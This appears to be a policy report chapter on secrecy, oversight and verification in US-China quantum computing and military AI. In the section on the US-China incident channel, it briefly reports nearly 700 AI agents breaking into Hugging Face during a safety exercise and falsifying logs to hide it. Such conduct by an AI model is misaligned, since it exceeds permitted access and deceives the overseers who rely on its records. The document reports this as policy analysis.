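China has reacted to American secrets too. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA in 2013 led Chinese planners to put new money into quantum key distribution, in the hope of unbreakable encryption. Chinese companies' patent applications for the technology rose from under 20 in 2012 to nearly 40 in 2013, though some of these were probably already in preparation when the leaks began in June 2013. China had built its first quantum communication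 networks by 2009, so the leaks may have sped up its programme but did not start it.

The Commission says that Google's 2019 announcement that its quantum computer had outperformed conventional supercomputers also created a sense of urgency in Beijing. American export controls on the telecommunications company Huawei and on military-linked supercomputing laboratories added to that urgency. Greater openness would not necessarily have slowed the competition, because China was responding partly to results that Google had published.

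Chinese official documents describe quantum technology more as a future industry than as a weapon, according to *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain*, a 2025 commentary by Elias Huber for RUSI, a British defence think tank. He writes that China's national security white paper calls the technology a "double-edged sword" but treats failure to develop as the greatest security risk. On AI, he contrasts American policymakers, who see an arms race to superintelligence, with President Xi Jinping, who emphasises practical uses and open-source software.

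Huber also argues that China's quantum sector is less subject to security controls than the American and British sectors. Leading Chinese researchers call for international collaboration, and the government encourages foreign involvement in the industry. The Commission says that China restricts collaboration. They could both be right if China welcomes foreigners in commercial work but keeps them out of its most sensitive laboratories. Huber advises scepticism about official promises of openness. A white paper for foreign readers is also poor evidence of what Chinese military planners privately believe about American programmes.

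### Restrictions on both sides

Since 2018 each country has made it harder for the other to obtain its technology or information. The main steps that affect quantum research are:

| Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Begins a review of export controls on emerging technologies, including quantum | |
| 2020 | | Requires approval to export quantum encryption and some cooling technology |
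| 2021 | Blacklists eight quantum organisations | |
| 2023 | Orders limits on American investment in Chinese quantum technology | Widens its legal definition of espionage |
| 2024 | Blacklists 22 more institutions, then controls exports of quantum computers and key components | Extends secrecy rules to "work secrets" |
| 2025 | | Replaces the names of most science ministry departments with numbers |

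The Entity List, an American trade blacklist, requires a licence for the sale of almost any American product to a listed organisation, and officials usually refuse it. In 2021 the Commerce Department justified its listings by citing military uses such as finding submarines and breaking encryption. *US Restricts Exports to Top Quantum Labs in China* (Taylor, 2024) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former export control official, who pointed out that the only justification for the 2024 listings was that the organisations took part in China's quantum industry. They included the University of Science and Technology of China, the country's leading quantum university.

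The blacklist generally does not prohibit joint basic research. But Taylor explains that the Pentagon can reject a grant application from a scientist with ties to a listed institution, or require the scientist's employer to manage the risk. A cautious American physicist might therefore avoid collaborating with a listed institution even when it is legal.

In *Technology Controls to Contain China's Quantum Ambitions Are Here*, Huber (2024) argues that these restrictions will make Chinese research harder to observe. In the past, many Chinese physicists worked with Pan Jianwei at Heidelberg University before moving to Hefei, so European colleagues knew them and their methods. Now even the leading groups in Hefei often have only Chinese members and collaborators. Huber attributes the field's reputation as a black box partly to its rapid growth and the language barrier.

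Export controls also remove a source of information about Chinese laboratories' equipment. When a Chinese laboratory buys a refrigerator from Finland, the supplier knows how large it is and where it went. Controls have pushed such laboratories towards Chinese suppliers, whose records foreign governments cannot easily see. The blacklisted company QuantumCTek now says that its refrigerators match foreign ones, and Origin Quantum, also blacklisted, claims that 80% of its computer comes from Chinese sources. The controls also limit what China can see of American work. IBM, for instance, blocks Chinese internet addresses from the service that lets outsiders use its quantum computers.

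The dates do not show that American controls caused Chinese secrecy. China introduced its 2020 export rule before the United States blacklisted any Chinese quantum organisations, and its later secrecy laws apply to far more than quantum research. Huber's argument rests mainly on conversations with researchers. A stronger test would compare joint papers, foreign visits and equipment sales before and after each measure, in quantum research and in a field the controls did not cover.

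China has kept part of its quantum sector open. In October 2025 it connected Zuchongzhi-3 to a cloud service for remote users, and Chinese media reported an order from Pakistan for a Hanyuan-1. Companies have to show their products to sell them, so the restrictions probably mainly hide the early research and supply chains that outsiders used to learn about through colleagues and sales.

Many of the institutions that the United States blacklisted in 2024 publish in international journals. A laboratory that hides its work may be less likely to be blacklisted, which gives laboratories an incentive to be secretive.

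### Why AI is different

China is much more open about AI. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released models that anyone can download, so American researchers can test them directly instead of relying on Chinese claims. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission contrasts this openness with the secrecy around quantum research.

The difference makes commercial sense, because a company that gives away a model can attract developers and spread its technology. Like a published paper, a released model shows only the minimum its developer can do. Open models still make observers less likely to greatly overestimate or underestimate Chinese AI companies, but they reveal much less about military uses.

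### Why states reveal weapons on purpose

Secrecy can also defeat a weapon's purpose, because a weapon cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States had weapons in orbit. This was the first public acknowledgement of a capability that outsiders had long assumed existed, according to ABC News' *Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space* (2026). A Space Force spokesperson said that openness strengthens deterrence and prevents miscalculation.

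Defense Daily's *Meink* reports that American officials had until then refused to settle the question because they believed uncertainty was the better deterrent. The United States has thus used both silence and disclosure to deter rivals.

Meink would not say what kind of weapons they were or whether anyone had tested them. He explains in Western Standard's *US confirms it has weapons in space* that revealing a capability can help deter an enemy but revealing too much can undermine the advantage. Outlook India's *US Air Force Admits Deploying Weapons In Orbit To Deter Rivals* reports that Clayton Swope of CSIS disagreed with this balance, objecting that China and Russia would need at least a rough idea of how destructive the weapons were and what would make the United States use them. Another analyst thought the weapon might only be a jammer. Without more detail, Chinese and Russian planners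 may prepare for something much worse, as American planners did when they knew Soviet missiles existed but not how many there were.

Revealing superiority can also provoke a rival. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how far ahead the American nuclear force was, which showed Moscow that its bluff had failed. The next year Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Cuba's communist government, but the missiles also offered a quick way to threaten more American cities with a weapon he already had in large numbers. The September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for such missiles at 250 to 300.

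A state with a codebreaking quantum computer would have much less reason to announce it, since its targets would change their encryption. AI that finds flaws in an enemy's software is an intermediate case. A government could announce that it had such a system to deter an attack, but if it proved the claim by naming the flaws, the enemy could fix them.

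## What laws, audits and inspections can reach

Governments usually reveal a weapon only when they expect to gain from doing so. AI laws and treaties rarely force them to reveal more, because the main ones exclude defence.

### Military exemptions in AI laws

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and requires the makers of high-risk systems to test and document them. Article 2 exempts systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", if police borrowed an army's surveillance system to look for suspects, the Act would apply to the police use. A company that sells a general-purpose model to European businesses must also follow the Act's rules for that model, even if an army is among its customers. But a separate copy that the company adapted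 for the army alone would be exempt. The Act also exempts AI that developers build solely for scientific research, which would exclude much of a laboratory's work even without the military exemption.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international human rights law. The treaty excludes defence without that condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters took this sentence almost word for word from the organisation's founding statute of 1949, which excludes defence from its remit.

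In the United States, most federal agencies must publish a yearly list of how they use AI. The latest list has about 3,600 entries, roughly double the previous year's (Government Executive, 2026). The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2025) exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from the list. The Pentagon keeps a separate internal inventory, which government auditors found incomplete.

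The Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, must file a list of its AI uses. But it can omit AI that forms part of a national security system, such as a classified network or a weapon. It can also omit basic and applied research, unless the research is aimed at a particular application for the department's own use. A weapons laboratory could therefore leave out even an unclassified AI experiment.

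Unlike the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon must publish a summary whenever it waives the government's minimum safety practices for high-impact AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets those practices but does not cover national security systems, so the summaries would concern matters such as personnel decisions or medical care.

### Oversight behind closed doors

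Secret programmes have overseers, but most overseers cannot publish what they learn. American intelligence agencies must keep two congressional committees informed of their activities, and the Pentagon reports its most restricted programmes to the committees that control its budget and policy. For a few programmes, the defence secretary can limit these reports to the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee. Those members may have no cleared adviser who understands machine learning or quantum error correction, and they cannot ask an outside expert.

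Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, have staff with security clearances and can demand documents. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an inquiry that involves intelligence or war plans, but Congress must then receive an explanation. The inspector general does publish some work on military AI, including a redacted 2022 evaluation of Project Maven. It examined how officials monitored the project's contracts, not how often its software was wrong. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others.

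The Pentagon's main internal rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and since updated (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons classed as semi-autonomous can skip the senior review, so the definitions matter a great deal. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating as the Pentagon puts more AI into weapons.

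A president can also rewrite such rules quickly. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It also ordered a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. Agencies that exempt a company from the memorandum's contract rules must report this to two presidential advisers, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress or the public.

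The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one that came with a public framework banning certain uses of AI, listing others that needed extra scrutiny and setting minimum safeguards. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum promises to respect civil liberties but gives agencies little idea how. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House calls the old rules a burden that slowed adoption, and relies on commanders and agency heads to answer for how their staff use AI.

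Members of Congress without access to the closed briefings can ask questions in public. In a letter about the directive, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. He asked for answers within the month, but the Pentagon does not have to answer a single senator's letter.

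Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops a weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. China is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own policy requires similar reviews. Neither has to publish the results, and few states do. Reviews can also be quick. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons that generally allows lawyers ten days once they have the information they need. That may be enough for a radio jammer, but it would be very short for a learning system whose behaviour depends on its data.

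### Training models on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported a plan that would test these arrangements. An extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* describes secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified material. The companies' models could already answer questions about classified documents. Answering questions about a document doesn't change the model, but a model trained on the document may later reproduce part of it.

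Training on classified data would take place in data centres that the government has approved for classified projects, using a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that officials wanted to try the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. A defence official expected the training to make models more accurate at certain tasks. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests one reason is that a model could learn from past events that never became public.

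Inside government, a model trained on secrets from several compartments could reveal them to people who aren't cleared to see them. An analyst cleared for satellite images might ask an innocent question and get an answer that draws on a human spy's report. Agencies could train a separate model for each compartment, but each would then learn from less data. OMB's rules for civilian AI tell agencies to consider whether a model might reveal sensitive details of its training data, and to stop suppliers from using government data to improve commercial products without permission. National security systems are exempt from these rules, even though a leak from them could do the most harm.

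Outside evaluators could examine the commercial model before the Pentagon copied it. They could also repeat the trial on satellite images and measure how much of its training data a model retains. But they could not check which secrets went into the Pentagon's version, whether it combined information from different compartments or how often it made serious mistakes. They also could not assume that the original model's safety tests still applied. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless.

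The military may want AI models that refuse fewer requests. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a lawsuit under the freedom of information law revealed that the military had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A soldier planning a lawful strike has an obvious reason to want this, since a civilian chatbot might refuse to discuss explosives. The contract records show what the military asked for, but outsiders would need access to the finished model to see which refusals had been removed.

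Evaluators with clearances could plant invented sentences in the training data and then try to make the model repeat them. If 3,000 attempts produced no leak, they could be 95% confident that the leak rate for such attempts was below about one in 1,000. That might still be too high, because if 10,000 people each asked 20 similar questions a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 200 leaks a day. The result would also be a poor guide to how often a spy with cleverer questions would succeed.

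The Pentagon did not comment on the plan, but the usual official case for secrecy applies. A list of training data would show an enemy what American intelligence can collect, and a list of the model's failures would show how to deceive the model. This is a good reason to hide data and detailed test results, but a weaker one to hide the rules, because the earlier framework was public while the systems it governed stayed secret. The government could also publish who tested a model, whether the testers were independent of its developers and whether anyone overruled them.

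Companies have sometimes acted as an outside check through their contracts. Anthropic wanted terms that would keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", Vincent reports, and then declared the company a risk to its supply chain, which led to court cases. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system that American forces depend on. An army has good reason to prevent a supplier from switching off its software during a war, but the rule also leaves a company that discovers misuse with little power to stop it.

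### Verifying limits on AI research

An agreement between rival states would need stronger checks, because neither side would trust the other's inspectors general. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres did only what their owners declared, and that nobody has a large hidden one. They propose six layers of verification:

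- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues think that each layer could verify compliance on its own if states built it fully. The first three still need a lot of research, and a determined state could probably get round today's versions. The last three are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work against people loyal to a secret project.

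A declaration would list a state's large data centres, the chips in them and the work they had done. Inspectors could rerun small pieces of a declared training run on computers that both sides trusted, and check that the results matched. They would then compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in that time. If a site with 10,000 H100s declared that they had run at 40% of full speed for 90 days, but they had really run at 45%, the difference would be about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two well-known models with roughly 10²¹ operations or fewer. A five-point error at one site could therefore hide nearly 4,000 experiments of that size.

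Rules on research are harder to verify than rules on giant training runs. Baker and colleagues consider only training runs that use thousands of chips for months. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asks how states could enforce a ban on research that would make AI more capable. His June 2026 study lists 28 methods, some of which only discourage violations. He concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, and that no known method could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100 chips.

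A small secret laboratory would still have trouble using what it discovered. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so its researchers would eventually want thousands of chips. If they used a large declared data centre, inspectors reviewing the training code there might notice an unfamiliar method. Scher considers this review especially valuable, although a state with a large enough hidden site could avoid it.

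Whistleblowers could reveal sites that inspectors had missed. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum for informants' families and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. If each member of staff independently had a 0.1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, a project with 1,000 people would have a 63% chance of being exposed that year, and one with 50 people a 5% chance. Real projects would be harder to expose because they would choose their staff for loyalty. AI that can do research by itself would also make exposure less likely, since fewer people would know about the project.

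Interviews need less preparation. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but an official in the room could frighten the researcher into silence. Before the 2003 war, many Iraqi scientists would talk to United Nations inspectors only with a witness or a tape recorder present. Lie detectors are unlikely to solve the problem, because although the CIA and NSA use them on their own staff, scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening.

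The chemical weapons treaty also allows challenge inspections. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. No state has ever requested one. The host may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors looking for nerve gas can still take samples, but in an AI laboratory most of the evidence would be on the computers.

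These methods would face different obstacles in a defence laboratory:

| Method | What it could establish | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | How much computing capacity the state admits to | The state can omit a secret site |
| Power sensors | Whether chips did more work than declared | Estimates may be too rough to expose small experiments |
| Devices between chips | Whether the declared work matches the data traffic | A rival would have to help vet equipment on a classified network |
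| Automatic code review | Whether code contains a banned method | Both sides must trust the software that reads it |
| Interview | Whether accounts agree | Staff may fear punishment |
| Whistleblowing | Whether a hidden project exists | Telling foreign inspectors a secret is normally a crime |

Inspectors could probably start with equipment at a laboratory's edge, counting the chips that arrive and measuring the electricity that enters without reading any secret data. Automatic code review would reveal more. Scher imagines software that reads everything and reports only whether it found a violation. But each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in that software, and the bugs in Google's published proof checker show how easily even careful programmers can miss one. American staff who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general have some legal protection, but they would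 have none if they took secrets to an international body, unless a treaty changed the law.

Scher warns, as do Baker and colleagues, that governments could misuse such powers to spy on people or suppress legitimate research. Inspections also involve a trade-off between transparency and security, because a state could use them to learn about unrelated weapons.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear inspection is the usual model for AI, but it offers no precedent for routine international inspection of secret work at a defence laboratory in a leading AI state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium to bombs. Its inspectors measure material, seal containers and install cameras. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so they know how large a discrepancy matters. The Non-Proliferation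 Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the same inspections, and the IAEA does not inspect weapons design at Los Alamos or its Chinese and Russian counterparts.

Iraq showed the weakness of checking only declarations. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings there. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA gained wider powers, including short-notice visits, in states that accept them. Its analysts also read scientific papers for signs of undeclared work, and Scher thinks inspectors could easily do the same for AI.

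The closest precedent for Scher's automatic code review is equipment that the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed from 1996 to 2002 to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. It never came into use. A detector would measure the material inside a closed container, and a barrier would hide the measurements and show only a green or red light. Inspectors could then confirm that the container held weapons plutonium without learning how the bomb worked. Even this simple test was difficult to design, because each side had to be sure that the light showed the true result and that no secret data could leak. An automatic code review would have to check for something much less clearly defined than the presence of plutonium.

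AI also lacks a material like plutonium. Chips come closest, since states can count them, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy. An inspector who accounted for every chip could not tell whether a copy of the model had left the building.

### Inspecting quantum computers

Quantum computing is even harder to describe in a declaration. Krelina's 2025 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gives the usual ratios of physical to logical qubits. At those ratios, a state that declared 10,000 physical qubits might have anything from a handful of useful logical qubits to about a hundred, or more with newer error-correcting codes. An agreement would need to cover error rates and running times as well as qubit counts.

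Inspectors could ask the owner of a quantum computer to run test calculations, but the owner could hide the machine's real performance by adding noise or using a worse error-correcting code. The tests would therefore show only the least that the machine can do. States are more likely to agree to exchange limited information about quantum sensors than to allow inspections of the submarines and aircraft that carry them.

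### Deciding when to disclose a broken code

A government can also improve its own decisions about secrecy without a treaty. When an American agency finds an unknown flaw in software, the government has to choose between telling the maker, who can repair it, and keeping it secret for use in spying. Under rules the White House published in 2017, a board from several agencies makes that choice. Its members consider how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it is for intelligence. If they keep it secret, they review the decision every year. The process has exceptions, such as flaws a foreign partner supplied on condition of secrecy. In an official report for 2023, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws that year, but not how many it had kept.

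A similar board could decide what to do with a codebreaking discovery, such as a much better quantum algorithm or a weakness in post-quantum encryption. The main difference is how long a repair takes. Suppose a secret attack is worth $1 billion a year to an intelligence agency, and a rival has a 10% chance each year of finding and using it, which would cost $20 billion. If users could change their encryption at once, disclosure would prevent an average loss of $2 billion a year, so the board should disclose. If they could change only a quarter of it each year, disclosure would save $0.5 billion in the first year, and the board would prefer secrecy.

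A board that only ever looked one year ahead could repeat that choice indefinitely. But over four years, the savings would be $0.5 billion, $1 billion, $1.5 billion and $2 billion, a total of $5 billion, compared with $4 billion for secrecy. The board would therefore have to consider the whole changeover and start long before anyone expected an attack.

The board could also release only part of what it knew. Google, for example, published the computing resources its elliptic-curve attack would need but withheld the circuits. If the secret were a working quantum computer, the government could tell everyone to adopt post-quantum encryption sooner and cite public progress as the reason. This would protect its own citizens without revealing the machine, though it would also warn the machine's targets. If the secret were a flaw in post-quantum encryption itself, switching early could make matters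 worse, and the board would have to name the algorithm to avoid.

Such a process would apply only to what the government knows. Companies such as Google and Anthropic would still decide for themselves how to release their codebreaking results.

### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for the United States and China to tell each other about AI incidents. The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly the same, though the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

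VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that neither the United States nor China defined what counts as an incident, explained how their hotline would work or named the agencies that would use it. Trump said that AI had taken up little of his talks with Xi and that the United States would not share its advances while it was ahead.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who expected the channel to cover incidents such as AI agents breaking into computers in either country. In one recent example, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass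 on.

Defence laboratories would be the most difficult case, because reporting a runaway agent might mean admitting that a secret cyber weapon exists, while a company would be admitting only to an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with nuclear weapons, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Each already knew that the other had such weapons, so a warning revealed relatively little. A government could reveal less in an AI warning by describing what the other side should disconnect or repair without explaining where the program came from.

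A channel is useful only if officials answer it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks the new channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

### The unwritten agreement on human control

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports an interview the next day in which the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also described a narrower promise, that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. This version would allow a machine to decide on smaller attacks by itself. Rediff's *Humans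 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

That month, Voice of America reported that Bessent's version did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. It is unclear which operations count as major, whether a person must approve each target, and what either country would do if it suspected a breach.

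American policy shows how loosely such words can be interpreted. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a Pentagon official's statement that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been "in the loop". The 2023 version of the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but allows weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on. Both countries could claim to keep humans involved while giving them very different amounts of control.

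Outsiders would struggle to check whether a military kept a promise to have a person approve attacks. The same drone might wait for approval or attack automatically, depending on a software setting that satellites cannot detect. Even a log of approvals would not show whether the operator had time to think. A promise about how commanders use AI also does not limit what a laboratory may develop.

Unverified promises can still be useful inside a government. Scher suggests that leaders publicly forbid secret projects and order their staff to report any. He cites a 1973 order in which the CIA's director told employees to report activities outside the agency's legal role. Their reports filled almost 700 pages, most of which the CIA released in 2007. If a leader put a promise about military AI into a written order, staff could report violations in a similar way because they would know what counted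 as one.

An earlier agreement came closer to that. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed in writing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which each government already reserved for its highest leaders. The diplomatic channel that had opened in Geneva that May was less durable and, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, did not survive the change of American administration.
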